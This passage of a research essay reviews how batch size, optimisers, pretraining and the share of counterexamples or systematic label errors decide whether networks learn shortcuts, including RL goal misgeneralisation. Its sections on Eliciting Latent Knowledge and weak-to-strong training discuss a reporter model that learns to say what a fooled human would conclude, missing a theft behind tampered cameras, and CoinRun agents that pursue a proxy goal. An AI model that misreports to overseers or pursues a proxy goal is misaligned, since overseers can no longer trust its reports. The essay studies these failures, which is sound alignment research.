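The weights usually have to cross a barrier of higher loss to get from one region to another. In the standard theory, the waiting time to cross grows roughly as $e^{b/T}$, where $b$ is the height of the barrier and $T$ is the temperature. With a barrier of 0.01 nats and the temperature from the second row of the table, this factor is about 360,000. Halving the batch size reduces it to about 600. *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* (2020) reports simulations, with 100 escapes per setting, in which the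 escape rate did depend exponentially on the learning rate, the batch size and the sharpness of the minimum. Artificial noise of equal strength in all directions favoured flat minima much less than gradient noise did.

The wide region may belong to a shortcut rather than the intended solution. Scimeca and colleagues found signs that color, the shortcut networks prefer, takes up more of the weight space than shape does. On that evidence, a higher temperature should make shortcuts more common.

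### What finite steps add to the loss

Experiments on batch size suggest the opposite. *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning* (Mirzaie, Alipanah and colleagues, 2026) found that networks trained with minibatches rely less on shortcuts when the learning rate is larger and the batches are smaller. Full-batch training did not have this benefit and could increase reliance on shortcuts.

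Their explanation starts from the fact that a step of finite size does not follow the slope exactly. Paper Notes' summary of the paper gives the losses that the two methods approximately minimise instead:

$$L_{\text{full}} = L + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\|\nabla L\|^2, \qquad L_{\text{mini}} = L + \frac{\eta}{4m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\|\nabla L_k\|^2,$$

where $L_k$ is the loss on the $k$-th of $m$ batches. The average of the squared batch gradients is the square of the average gradient plus the variance between batches. Minibatch training therefore has an extra penalty of $\eta/4$ times that variance, which is proportional to $\eta/B$.

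The shortcut solution has high gradient variance because ordinary pictures and counterexamples push the background weight in opposite directions. In a network that uses only the background, with 99% confidence, these pushes cancel on average, so the full-batch penalty for that weight is zero, but the per-picture gradient has a variance of 0.0099. In a network that uses only the animal, with 99% confidence, the variance on the same weight is 2,500 times smaller.

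This penalty can be very small, however. With a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 8, it is 0.00003 nats for the background weight, compared with a loss gap of 0.056. If the background signal is ten times as strong, the gradients are ten times as large and the penalty rises to 0.003 nats. In a deep network, such terms add up over millions of weights, so the total could matter, but the simple example doesn't show that it does.

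The proofs use a linear classifier with two inputs, a perfect feature and a shortcut of strength $A$ that fails on a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples. If $\varepsilon$ is below one third and both $A$ and the dataset are large enough, full-batch training gives the shortcut a larger weight than the original loss would, by an amount that grows with the learning rate. For minibatch training the change in this weight is at most about

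$$\eta\,\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}\left(c_1 - c_2\,\frac{A}{B}\right),$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The change is negative when the batch is small compared with the strength of the shortcut. A strong shortcut therefore leaves room for larger batches, although Paper Notes describes the condition as if strong shortcuts required smaller ones.

Mirzaie and colleagues then trained deep networks on data in which 5% of the examples were counterexamples. For each batch size, the table gives the highest worst-group accuracy across six learning rates. The Dominoes pictures pair a handwritten digit with a photograph, and the digit is the shortcut.

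| Batch size | Waterbirds | Celebrity faces | Dominoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 79.7% | 46.0% | 59.3% |
| 16 | 77.7% | 51.9% | 56.3% |
| 32 | 73.2% | 45.3% | 49.4% |
| 64 | 67.9% | 40.5% | 51.9% |
| 128 | 70.4% | 44.3% | 50.0% |
| 256 | 68.2% | 45.0% | 43.4% |

Small batches did best, but there was no clear trend above a batch size of 32 on the bird or face datasets. On two other image datasets, the differences were below 4 points. For a given batch size, worst-group accuracy kept rising with the learning rate after average accuracy had levelled off. At still higher rates, training became unstable and both fell. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, also found that large learning rates help against shortcuts and compare well with other hyperparameters and regularisers.

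On language data, the researchers fixed the learning rate and varied only the batch size. When BERT was trained to detect toxic comments, its worst-group accuracy fell from 60.7% with batches of 8 to 53.7% with batches of 128, while average accuracy rose slightly from 91.8% to 92.0%. This is good evidence that small batches do more than improve training in general. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, increasing the batch size from 8 to 256 lowered worst-group accuracy by only 1.6 points and average accuracy by 2.8 points, so the larger batches may simply have trained the model less well. If all runs made the same number of passes over the data, those with batches of 8 also took 32 times as many steps as those with batches of 256, which alone could help the model learn a feature that it learns slowly.

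In a forum post, johnswentworth derived a related bias by treating minibatch training as a random walk. The weights drift toward regions where the gradients of different examples vary less, and the drift is again proportional to $\eta/B$. Similarly, a grain of pollen in water moves quickly through hot regions and lingers in cold ones. Steven Byrnes objected in the comments that air molecules move more slowly through a rock pile, yet air does not collect in its gaps. Whether the drift occurs seems to depend on whether the noise is set by where a step starts or where it ends. Minibatch training calculates the gradient before it moves the weights, which supports the derivation.

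The benefit of small batches may disappear when a network never trains on the same example twice. *Beyond Implicit Bias* compared batch sizes on image and language data and found that, in such training, small batches only save computation and do not favour better solutions. Mirzaie and colleagues' benchmarks are small datasets that networks usually train on many times, so their batch-size results are a poor guide to pretraining a language model mostly on new text.

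### Noise in the data and noise from the optimiser

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* finds the same contrast between full-batch and minibatch training by treating training as a game. Each training example is a player whose strategy is to strengthen one of two subnetworks, one for the shortcut and one for the intended feature. A player's payoff is the drop in its own loss after the update. Strategies with higher payoffs spread, and a few players switch strategies at random.

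Each example's payoff depends on what the other examples support. For one set of values the model allows, an example that supports the intended feature gets 1.1 if the update also favours that feature and −0.55 if the update favours the shortcut. An example that supports the shortcut gets 0.275 and 0.55 in the same two cases. All the examples are better off if they all support the intended feature, but supporting it gives an example a higher payoff only if more than 57% of the others do too.

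In full-batch training, all examples share one update. Thousands would have to switch to the intended feature by chance at about the same time, so in the long run every example ends up supporting the shortcut. With batches of 32, a single batch can be enough to reverse this result. If all 32 examples in it happen to support the intended feature, they get 1.1 while the others get 0.55, and their strategy spreads until every example supports the intended feature. But these results apply to infinitely long training with very rare random switches, and 32 rare switchers among 10,000 pictures would practically never land in the same batch. The theorems also assume that the two subnetworks already exist and share no neurons.

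A second version of the model separates two kinds of noise. Noise in the data gives the network something to memorise, which gradually obscures the real features. Noise from the optimiser disturbs the balance between the strategies. In simulations that started with a much stronger shortcut subnetwork, the intended subnetwork overtook it when data noise was low (0.3) and optimiser noise was high (0.4). Either raising the data noise to 0.8 or lowering the optimiser noise to 0.1 kept the shortcut ahead.

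Experiments with coloured digits matched this pattern. The colour agreed with the class in 90% of the pictures. Adding random noise to the pictures made networks rely more on colour, and smaller batches made them rely on it less. In one comparison, full-batch training and training with batches of 128 both reached 100% training accuracy. The gradients of individual pictures still grouped by colour after full-batch training, but grouped by digit after minibatch training. Accuracy on new pictures from the same source was similar, at 97.1% after full-batch training and 98.1% after minibatch training. Both figures are above the 90% that colour alone allows, so both networks had learned to use the digits.

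### Adam

Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. *Adam*, a widely used optimiser for language models, also divides each weight's step by the typical recent size of that weight's gradient. Suppose a weight gets a gradient of size $G$ in a share $p$ of the batches and none in the rest. Its average gradient is $pG$, so under gradient descent it moves at $p$ times the speed of a weight that gets $G$ in every batch. Its root-mean-square gradient is $\sqrt p\,G$, so under Adam the ratio is roughly $\sqrt p$. If 0.1% of examples are counterexamples and a batch holds 32 examples, the ratio for a weight that responds only to counterexamples is 3% under gradient descent and 18% under Adam.

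Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, compared the solutions that gradient descent and Adam learn. Their artificial data had one class in a single cluster on one side of the plane and the other class in two clusters on the opposite side, one above the other. The best boundary between the classes is bent, but a straight line does almost as well. Gradient descent turned all the neurons toward the horizontal axis and learned a straight line. Adam's neurons pointed in three directions and produced a bent boundary, which was only 0.3 percentage points more accurate on new data. The paper also proves that the two methods differ in this way for a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient.

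The difference was much larger when a shortcut was available. In one task, a coloured patch and a handwritten digit both determined the class in every training picture, so there was no loss gap. When the researchers swapped the patch colours in the test pictures, networks trained with minibatch gradient descent classified 66.6% of them correctly, and those trained with Adam classified 86% correctly.

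In a second task, a simple shortcut matched the label in 90% of the examples, and a complicated rule on eight bits matched it in all of them. A predictor that uses only the shortcut has a loss at least 0.325 nats higher than the rule can reach. Gradient descent reached a test accuracy of 89.6%, almost exactly what the shortcut alone achieves, while Adam reached 97.9%. The networks had similar training losses when compared, so faster fitting alone doesn't explain Adam's advantage here. The same loss gap was enough for Adam to learn most of the rule, but not for gradient descent.

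Networks trained with Adam can still rely heavily on a spurious feature. On Dominoes pictures in which the digit matched the label 95% of the time, worst-group accuracy was 14% with Adam and 1% with gradient descent. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised these figures to 85% and 71%, so the networks had learned more than their original accuracy suggested. Adam also did better on the worst group on Waterbirds, the celebrity faces and two language datasets after the researchers had tuned both optimisers.

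In theory, Adam could even make it easier to memorise the exceptions. For linear classifiers on separable data, Vasudeva and colleagues cite a proof that Adam tends toward the solution with the smallest maximum weight, whereas gradient descent minimises the sum of squared weights. In Puli and colleagues' task with 1,000 noise inputs, memorising one exception takes about a thousand weights of around 0.002 each, while using the stable feature alone takes a weight of 1. Memorising therefore seems to have a bigger advantage when only the largest weight counts than when the squares are summed.

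### Muon and other optimisers

*The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (Li, Tang and Zou, 2026) treats sign-based descent and the newer optimiser Muon as forms of steepest descent. Muon splits the update to each weight matrix into independent directions and gives them all the same strength, so a weak signal moves the weights as far as a strong one.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) describes how Muon changes the order in which a two-layer linear network learns features. Gradient descent learns them one at a time, and the time for each is inversely proportional to its strength $s$. A simplified Muon learns them all at once at the same speed and finishes each in a time proportional to $\sqrt s$, so a feature 100 times weaker than another takes a tenth of the time.

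Learning at equal speed can hurt generalisation. In another experiment, a linear network had to translate between seven input formats and seven output formats, but trained on only 14 of the 49 combinations. All of them followed the same simple rule. Minibatch gradient descent found the rule and got the untrained combinations right. Simplified Muon also reached a training loss near zero, but it memorised each trained combination separately and failed on the others.

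The features an optimiser amplifies can also change during training. *Sharpness-aware minimisation* computes each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. Moon et al. (2026) report in *Minor First, Major Last* that one version of it amplifies minor features early in training, while major ones dominate later, so which features matter most could depend on how long training lasts.

Dragutinović and colleagues also trained networks on handwritten digits, adding one bright pixel to each image so that the digit and the pixel's position both predicted every label. Networks trained with gradient descent ended up relying more on the digit, and those trained with Muon more on the pixel. They then varied the pixel's brightness and compared each network's best accuracy on digits without the pixel. Gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, and Muon did better when it was bright.

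A loss-gap threshold measured with one optimiser, learning rate and batch size therefore may not hold for others. A fixed conversion factor is unlikely to correct for the difference, because changing the brightness of a single pixel reversed which optimiser did better.

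## How many counterexamples change what a language model learns

The loss gap needed to decide which solution a network learns also depends on what the network has learned before. Language models are well suited to measuring this because developers train them in two stages. A model first learns to predict the words of a large body of text (*pretraining*), then learns a particular task from far fewer examples (*fine-tuning*). Researchers can fine-tune many copies of a model on data with a known share of counterexamples and test which rule each copy has learned.

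### Grammar against surface cues

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, built 20 tasks in which a model labels sentences and could learn either of two rules. One rule is about grammar, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and the other is about the surface of the sentence, such as whether it contains the word "the". In the basic version, both rules label every training sentence correctly, so the loss gap is zero. In three other versions, 10, 30 or 100 of the 10,000 training sentences (0.1%, 0.3% or 1%) are counterexamples, which the surface rule labels incorrectly.

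They fine-tuned 13 versions of RoBERTa. They had pretrained twelve of these themselves, three on each of four amounts of text, and the thirteenth was the public version, pretrained on about 30 billion words. They then tested each model on new kinds of sentences for which the two rules always give different answers. The score is the correlation between the model's answers and those of the grammatical rule. It is 1 for a model that always follows the grammar, −1 for one that always follows the surface cue, and 0 for one that favours neither.

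Without counterexamples, every model except the public one scored mostly below zero. At each amount of pretraining from 10 million words up, the scores moved from mostly negative to mostly positive within a fairly narrow range of counterexample shares. The loss gaps in the table are for a predictor that uses only the surface cue.

| Words of pretraining | Share of counterexamples at which grammar took over | Loss gap (nats) |
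|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Not completely, even at 1% | Above 0.056 |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% | 0.020 to 0.056 |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% | 0.020 to 0.056 |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% | 0.0079 to 0.020 |
| About 30 billion | Already mixed at 0% | 0 |

These ranges combine results from very different tasks. Models rarely used sentence length, even when the data contained no counterexamples to it, but they had a strong tendency to use capitalisation. When the choice was between detecting an irregular past tense and detecting that every word starts with a capital letter, the public model needed only 10 counterexamples to learn the grammatical rule. Models pretrained on 100 million or a billion words needed 100, and those pretrained on a million words never learned it.

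Most of the models could detect the grammatical features. Nearly all of them learned the grammatical rule when it was the only one that fitted the training data, although two of the four features took about 100 million words of pretraining. Most of the pretraining therefore changed which feature a model tended to use when more than one rule fitted. In Hermann and colleagues' terms, it made the grammatical features more available.

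The counterexamples had few chances to change what the model learned. With 10,000 sentences, batches of 16 and five passes over the data, training lasted about 3,100 steps, and 10 counterexamples would appear 50 times in all, or about once every 63 batches. The number and the share of counterexamples also rose together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. If the number matters rather than the share, as in Puli and colleagues' linear task, 0.1% of a million sentences might have a much larger effect than 0.1% of 10,000.

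Shinoda and colleagues needed shares of counterexamples about a hundred times as large to cancel BERT's shortcuts in question answering. Their criterion was different, but I suspect they needed more mainly because the intended solution was harder to learn. RoBERTa can detect a verb form almost without error, but BERT has difficulty finding the answer to a question in a passage, and counterexamples can only move a model toward a solution it can learn.

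### Predicting how much evidence a model needs

Even a fairly large share of counterexamples can be too small to stop a model from relying on a shortcut. BERT uses shared words to predict whether one sentence follows from another, although 10% of the pairs that share their words in the standard training data for this task contradict that shortcut. It does so even though a simple classifier can identify who did what to whom from BERT's internal representations with over 90% accuracy.

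Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that the amount of evidence a model needs depends on how easily it can extract the intended feature compared with the shortcut. They measured ease of extraction by description length, which they estimated much as Shinoda and colleagues did. They varied the share of examples that contained the shortcut but not the intended feature.

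In the first experiment, a small recurrent network was trained from scratch on lists of 10 numbers. The shortcut was the presence of the number 2, which had a description length of about 0.4 kilobits. When the intended feature was the presence of the number 1, with a description length of 0.29 kilobits, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the 200,000 examples contradicted the shortcut. When the intended feature was whether the first and last numbers were equal, with a description length of 398 kilobits, the network kept relying on the shortcut even when a large share of the examples contradicted it. A predictor that used only the shortcut would have a loss of at least 0.007 nats at 0.1% counterexamples and 0.26 nats at 10%. The loss gap at 0.1% was therefore enough for the network to learn the easy feature but far too small for it to learn the hard one.

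The main test used 20 pairs of features in English sentences, and the task was to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Lovering and colleagues started with 2,000 sentences and tried shares of counterexamples from 0% to 50%. For each pair, they recorded the lowest share at which a model was almost perfect and compared that share with the ratio of the shortcut's description length to the intended feature's. A higher ratio means the intended feature is relatively easier to extract.

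| Model | Rank correlation between the ratio and the share needed |
|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 |
| T5 | −0.67 |
| Recurrent network with pretrained word vectors | −0.58 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 |

The easier the intended feature was compared with the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the models needed to learn it. When it was easier than the shortcut, they learned it without any counterexamples.

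The correlations are strong partly because the quantities overlap. In the English tasks, Lovering and colleagues estimated the description length of the intended feature by training the model to tell counterexamples from ordinary positive examples, which is nearly what the model has to learn during fine-tuning. They also note that they have not shown that extractability is the cause. Showing this would require changing how extractable a feature is before fine-tuning and checking whether the threshold changes.

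All of their counterexamples contain the shortcut but not the intended feature. A model that answers yes only when both features are present therefore gets every training example right, so there is no loss gap between this rule and the intended one. The two rules differ only on examples that have the intended feature without the shortcut, and the training set contains none. Adding more counterexamples of the same kind cannot remove this ambiguity.

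### The same test with rewards

Reinforcement learning scores a model's outputs and makes those with a high score, or *reward*, more likely. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated the test in this setting with GPT-2, an early text generator, in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. The prompts were the openings of film reviews, and a second model rated how positive each continuation was. GPT-2 earned a high reward for a positive continuation when the prompt contained the intended feature and for a negative one when it didn't. In one task, the intended feature was a rating of at least 6 out of 10 at the start of the prompt, and the shortcut was the word "review".

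| Intended feature | Shortcut | Ratio of description lengths | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dash at the start | Even number of spaces | 5.64 | None |
| Dollar sign, placed first | Hash sign | 1.58 | None |
| Dollar sign, placed second | Hash sign | 1.33 | None |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | "A" at the start | 0.65 | 1% |
| Rating of 6 or more | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| Even number of spaces | Dash at the start | 0.19 | 50% |

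The last column gives the share of new counterexamples on which GPT-2 earned a high reward, and this share follows the ratio exactly. When training included no counterexamples, the average reward on prompts with only one of the two features also rose with the ratio. Cruz and colleagues report that the correlations are statistically significant and that they found similar results with a larger GPT-2 and in a second set of tasks, where the score measured toxicity.

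The 50% in the last row probably overstates what the model learned. At that share, only a quarter of the training prompts call for a positive continuation, and GPT-2's reward on those prompts dropped sharply. It seems to have learned to write negative text whatever the prompt, which earns a high reward on every counterexample without counting spaces. The blind spot appeared here too. On prompts with the intended feature alone, more counterexamples clearly helped in the rating task but not in most of the other tasks.

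Reinforcement learning may need a larger share of counterexamples than ordinary training. In a toy reinforcement learning task with lists of digits, Cruz and colleagues' small transformer needed 10% counterexamples to earn over 90% of the possible reward when the two features were equally easy to extract. Lovering and colleagues' recurrent network needed 0.1% in a similar task, but the networks, data and criteria differed, so the comparison is weak evidence. Cruz and colleagues also left out runs that failed to earn a high reward on prompts with neither feature, which could make training look more reliable than it was.

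### Mixtures that split the runs

A solution can also gain its advantage from a different part of the training data. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions. The hierarchical rule, which is correct in English, moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The linear rule moves the first auxiliary and produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" All the training questions fitted both rules.

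The difference came from a side task in which the model repeated a statement. These statements could have a clause between the subject and its verb, as in the sentence about the unicorn. The model learned to predict every word of the training text, and keeping track of which noun is the subject helps it predict the verb in such a sentence. Hierarchical processing therefore lowered the loss on the statements but did not change the loss on the questions.

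Without these interrupted sentences, none of 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule. When all 50,000 statements were interrupted, most runs learned it. Replacing 1% of them (500 statements) with uninterrupted sentences made runs much less likely to learn the hierarchical rule. With only 1% interrupted sentences, the runs consistently learned the linear rule. With none, accuracy on the test questions was about 25%, which is what random guessing would give, so the networks had learned neither rule.

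In between, the outcome depended on the seed. With 10% uninterrupted statements, the runs that settled ended with either 100% or 0% of the test questions right. In many others, accuracy on the test questions swung up and down throughout the 300,000 steps of training, while training loss and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed steady and nearly the same across seeds. The share of such runs that end up with one solution depends on when training stops, and using more seeds would not change that.

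The variety of the sentences mattered as well as their share. Qin and colleagues kept the number of interrupted statements at 50,000 and varied the number of sentence structures among them. With fewer than five structures, the networks applied the hierarchical rule only to structures they had seen and close relatives of those. With 5 to 20, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule. Ten thousand near-copies of one counterexample may therefore have less effect on which rule a network learns than a few hundred different ones, even though the copies create a larger loss gap.

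Direct evidence about the rule had a more predictable effect. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) describes a transformer trained on 100,000 ambiguous questions plus 10,000 ungrammatical ones that only the linear rule gets right. After a few thousand steps, it used the hierarchical rule on none of the test questions, and further training didn't change this. The ungrammatical examples made up 9% of the data and gave the unintended solution the lower loss.

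### When the labels are wrong

The same thing happens by accident whenever the people who label the data make mistakes. Each wrong label adds to the loss of a model that always gives the true answer, but a model that predicts what the labeller would say can avoid that loss.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem using an imaginary security system that guards a diamond. One model predicts what a camera will show after a series of actions. A second model, the *reporter*, uses the first model's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on situations they can judge for themselves. It could learn to translate the first model's calculations into plain answers, which the paper calls the *direct translator*. It could also learn to predict what a person would conclude from the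 video, which the paper calls the *human simulator*. If a thief steals the diamond and tampers with the camera, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is still in the room.

As long as people label every training example correctly, the translator and the human simulator give identical answers and have the same loss. When people mislabel an example, the human simulator copies the mistake and gets a lower loss than the translator. Christiano and colleagues mostly set mistakes aside because even without them, nothing in the training data favours the translator, which is already worrying.

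The size of the gap depends on how predictable the mistakes are. Suppose 1% of the labels on yes-or-no questions are wrong. A truthful model that allows for this assigns 99% probability to the true answer and has a loss of 0.056 nats, the same as for the cow pictures with 1% counterexamples. The table compares this model with the best possible simulator.

| Wrong labels | Truthful model's loss | Simulator's loss | Gap in the simulator's favour |
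|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of all examples, at random | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |
| Half of a recognisable 2% of examples | 0.056 | 0.014 | 0.042 |
| All of a recognisable 1% of examples | 0.056 | 0 | 0.056 |

Labelling errors create a gap in training loss only if they follow a pattern, because random errors can't be predicted. Systematic errors, such as those made by a labeller fooled by tampered cameras, create almost as large a gap as possible. As with counterexamples, checking the labels carefully enough to remove nine tenths of the systematic errors shrinks the gap only sevenfold.

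### Students of weaker teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how far models copy such errors. They fine-tuned a small language model on a task, let it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model from the GPT-4 family on those labels. The small model stands in for a human supervisor and the large one for a model that knows more than its supervisor. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

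$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}},$$

where the ceiling is the performance of the large model after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. A perfect imitator recovers nothing.

Imitation can have a much lower loss than truthfulness here. If a supervisor is wrong on 30% of yes-or-no questions, a truthful student has a loss of at least 0.61 nats on the supervisor's labels, while a perfect imitator has none, a gap 11 times that of the cow pictures. Yet students almost always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language datasets, they recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even when the supervisor was very weak, and the largest students often recovered more than half. Results on chess puzzles were mixed. When the task was to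 predict which of several chatbot answers people prefer, students typically recovered only about 10%.

The students did copy some of the errors. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have shared some of the mistakes. Agreement alone overstates the copying, since two models can fail on the same difficult question even if both learned from correct labels. The students' accuracy during training is better evidence. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose at first and then fell, well before it had seen all the training examples once. It must have been learning the pattern of the supervisor's errors rather than memorising individual labels, as networks do with the exceptions in Waterbirds.

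Stopping at the best moment therefore raised the recovered share by about 5 percentage points on the chatbot task. On the language datasets, it gained 15 points over training to the end and 10 points over stopping when agreement with the supervisor's labels was best. Choosing that moment requires correct labels, which the supervisor can't provide, so these gains measure the damage from copying but don't offer a remedy. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error that also suggest the strong model should not train too long on weak labels.

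#### The same error rate with different errors

Burns and colleagues also kept the number of wrong labels constant and changed which labels were wrong. When the errors were on random examples, students often kept improving throughout training. When the errors were on the longest questions, students learned to copy them much faster than they learned to copy a real supervisor's errors.

In the most extreme version, the researchers wrote the supervisor's answer into each question, so that copying it required no knowledge. The labels and the loss gap between a truthful student and a perfect imitator stayed the same, but the recovered share of the performance gap fell from about 20% to 0.2%. This is perhaps the clearest demonstration in language models that a loss gap affects what a model learns only if the model can easily find the lower-loss solution.

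Larger students copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to do so. Ease of imitation may also explain this result. A small model's errors are probably an odd and complicated pattern to a large model, which has nearly learned the correct answers already.

One remedy changes the loss by replacing the supervisor's label with a mixture of that label and the student's current answer, after rounding the student's answer to yes or no. Suppose the student puts 90% on yes, the supervisor says no, and both count equally. The target for yes is then 50% instead of 0%, so the error that drives the update falls from 0.9 to 0.4, and the example no longer pushes the student below 50%. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%.

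The research group EleutherAI later repeated the experiment with open models, training the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 on labels from a model with half a billion weights. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The remedy did better than ordinary training on 16 of them, but this could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.135$). Neither two rounds of letting the student relabel its own training data nor discarding the most suspicious tenth of the labels gave a consistent gain.

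EleutherAI explains the students' success in Bayesian terms. The data fit the supervisor's heuristics better than the truth, but the student's prior strongly favours the truth. A fixed prior outweighs the data only while data are scarce. With unlimited training on the supervisor's labels, the student should therefore learn to imitate the supervisor perfectly, as Burns and colleagues also note.

None of these thresholds carries over directly to current language models. The public RoBERTa has 125 million weights and was trained on about 30 billion words, while current models have been trained on trillions. If the trend in Warstadt and colleagues' results continues, current models should need very few counterexamples to rely on a feature that matters throughout their pretraining text. But they also learn from that text, in great detail, what people tend to say and what mistakes they make. Burns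 and colleagues therefore expect that imitating a human labeller will be much easier for future models than imitating a small model was for their students. If so, a smaller share of human errors could be enough for a model to learn the human simulator.

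## Small reward differences in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards rather than from correct answers. The network, called an *agent*, acts in a series of situations, and training makes an action more likely if it brought more reward than expected. The agent's *policy* is its way of choosing actions, and the *reward gap* between two policies is the difference between their average total rewards.

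A rare failure usually lowers reward by less than it raises cross-entropy loss. Suppose the total reward in each situation lies between 0 and 1. A policy that fails completely in 1% of situations and is perfect in the rest averages 0.01 less than the maximum reward, and one that fails in 0.1% averages 0.001 less. The reward gap shrinks tenfold, in proportion to the share of failures, whereas a classifier's loss gap shrinks only about sevenfold.

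The agent also has to try the better action before the reward can strengthen it. Suppose it chooses between two actions, worth 1 and 0, and picks the better one with probability $q$. The average update to the log-odds of the better action, $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, is then proportional to $q(1-q)$, which is tiny if the agent almost never tries that action. If the network is instead trained on labels that give the right answer, the update is proportional to $1-q$, which is largest when $q$ is near 0. The table shows how long $q$ takes to reach 50% in each case, with the same learning rate.

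| Starting probability of the better action | Time with labels | Time with rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.1 | 13 |
| 1% | 5.6 | 108 |
| 0.1% | 7.9 | 1,013 |

When a network learns from rewards, the time is roughly inversely proportional to the starting probability. Many algorithms add a small bonus for varied behaviour, which keeps $q$ from getting too small. The effect may be one reason Cruz and colleagues' transformer needed a larger share of counterexamples than Lovering and colleagues' recurrent network.

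### A coin at the end of every level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels, always with the coin against the wall at the right end. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and could earn points only that way. The reward gap between going for the coin and going to the end of the level was therefore zero.

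When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging the enemies. This happened consistently across random seeds. Langosco and colleagues call this behaviour *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

An agent that ignores the coin still bumps into it quite often. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) found that an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin was placed randomly, while a program that only moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better just because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

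Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. Agents went for the coin much more often when its position was random in just 2% of levels, or about 2,000 of the 100,000, and larger shares helped more. In a comment on jbkjr and Langosco (2021), *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, adamShimi read the published graph as showing that 2% cut the failures to about a third. The commenter also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share rose. Perhaps the random coins taught them that running right was not enough, before they had the skill to do anything else.

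The reward gap behind this change was very small. If an agent that ignores the coin misses about 41% of the randomly placed ones, then at a share of 2% it loses

$$0.02 \times 0.41 \approx 0.008,$$

or 0.8% of the available reward. Luck can easily hide such a difference. Suppose that one policy gets the coin in 90% of levels and another in 89.2%. Telling them apart at two standard errors takes about 12,000 attempts with each policy. If both could play the same levels with exactly the same luck, about 500 levels would do. A classifier always has this advantage, because the loss of any answer can be calculated on the same example, but an agent sees only the result of what it actually did. The training runs lasted 200 million time steps, so even at 1,000 steps per attempt they included 200,000 attempts, which is plenty.

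The frequent accidental contacts probably helped too. An agent that sometimes hits a coin while running to the right can discover that the coin ends the level with a reward, without first having to try something it almost never does.

#### Mazes

The same experiment gave a different result in a maze. The agent, a mouse looking for cheese, learned to go to the upper right corner because the cheese was always there during training. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. As the region grew, agents did better when the cheese was placed completely at random, but they kept using the location until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, however, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to find it wherever it was. Going to the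 corner first may add only a few steps for a mouse when the cheese is nearby, whereas an agent that jumps over a coin may miss the reward altogether.

In another maze, where location did not identify the goal, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line. They then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Color and shape had both identified the goal perfectly in training, so this is another zero-gap case, and the agent preferred color, as Scimeca and colleagues' image classifiers did.

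A shortcut can also be a useful step toward the reward. In a third game, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and it needed a key to open each one. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent often collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn goals like collecting keys partly because they are *denser*, meaning that the agent gets more chances to achieve them than to achieve the rewarded goal.

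### When a shortcut passes as nearly optimal

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved conditions under which a shortcut goal can survive training. A *level* is a complete description of one situation, such as the layout of a maze and the position of the cheese. The *true goal* is the one the designer rewards, and the *proxy goal* is the shortcut. In a *non-distinguishing* level, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. In a *distinguishing* level, which is the counterpart of a counterexample, some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible true reward by more than a fixed amount $C$.

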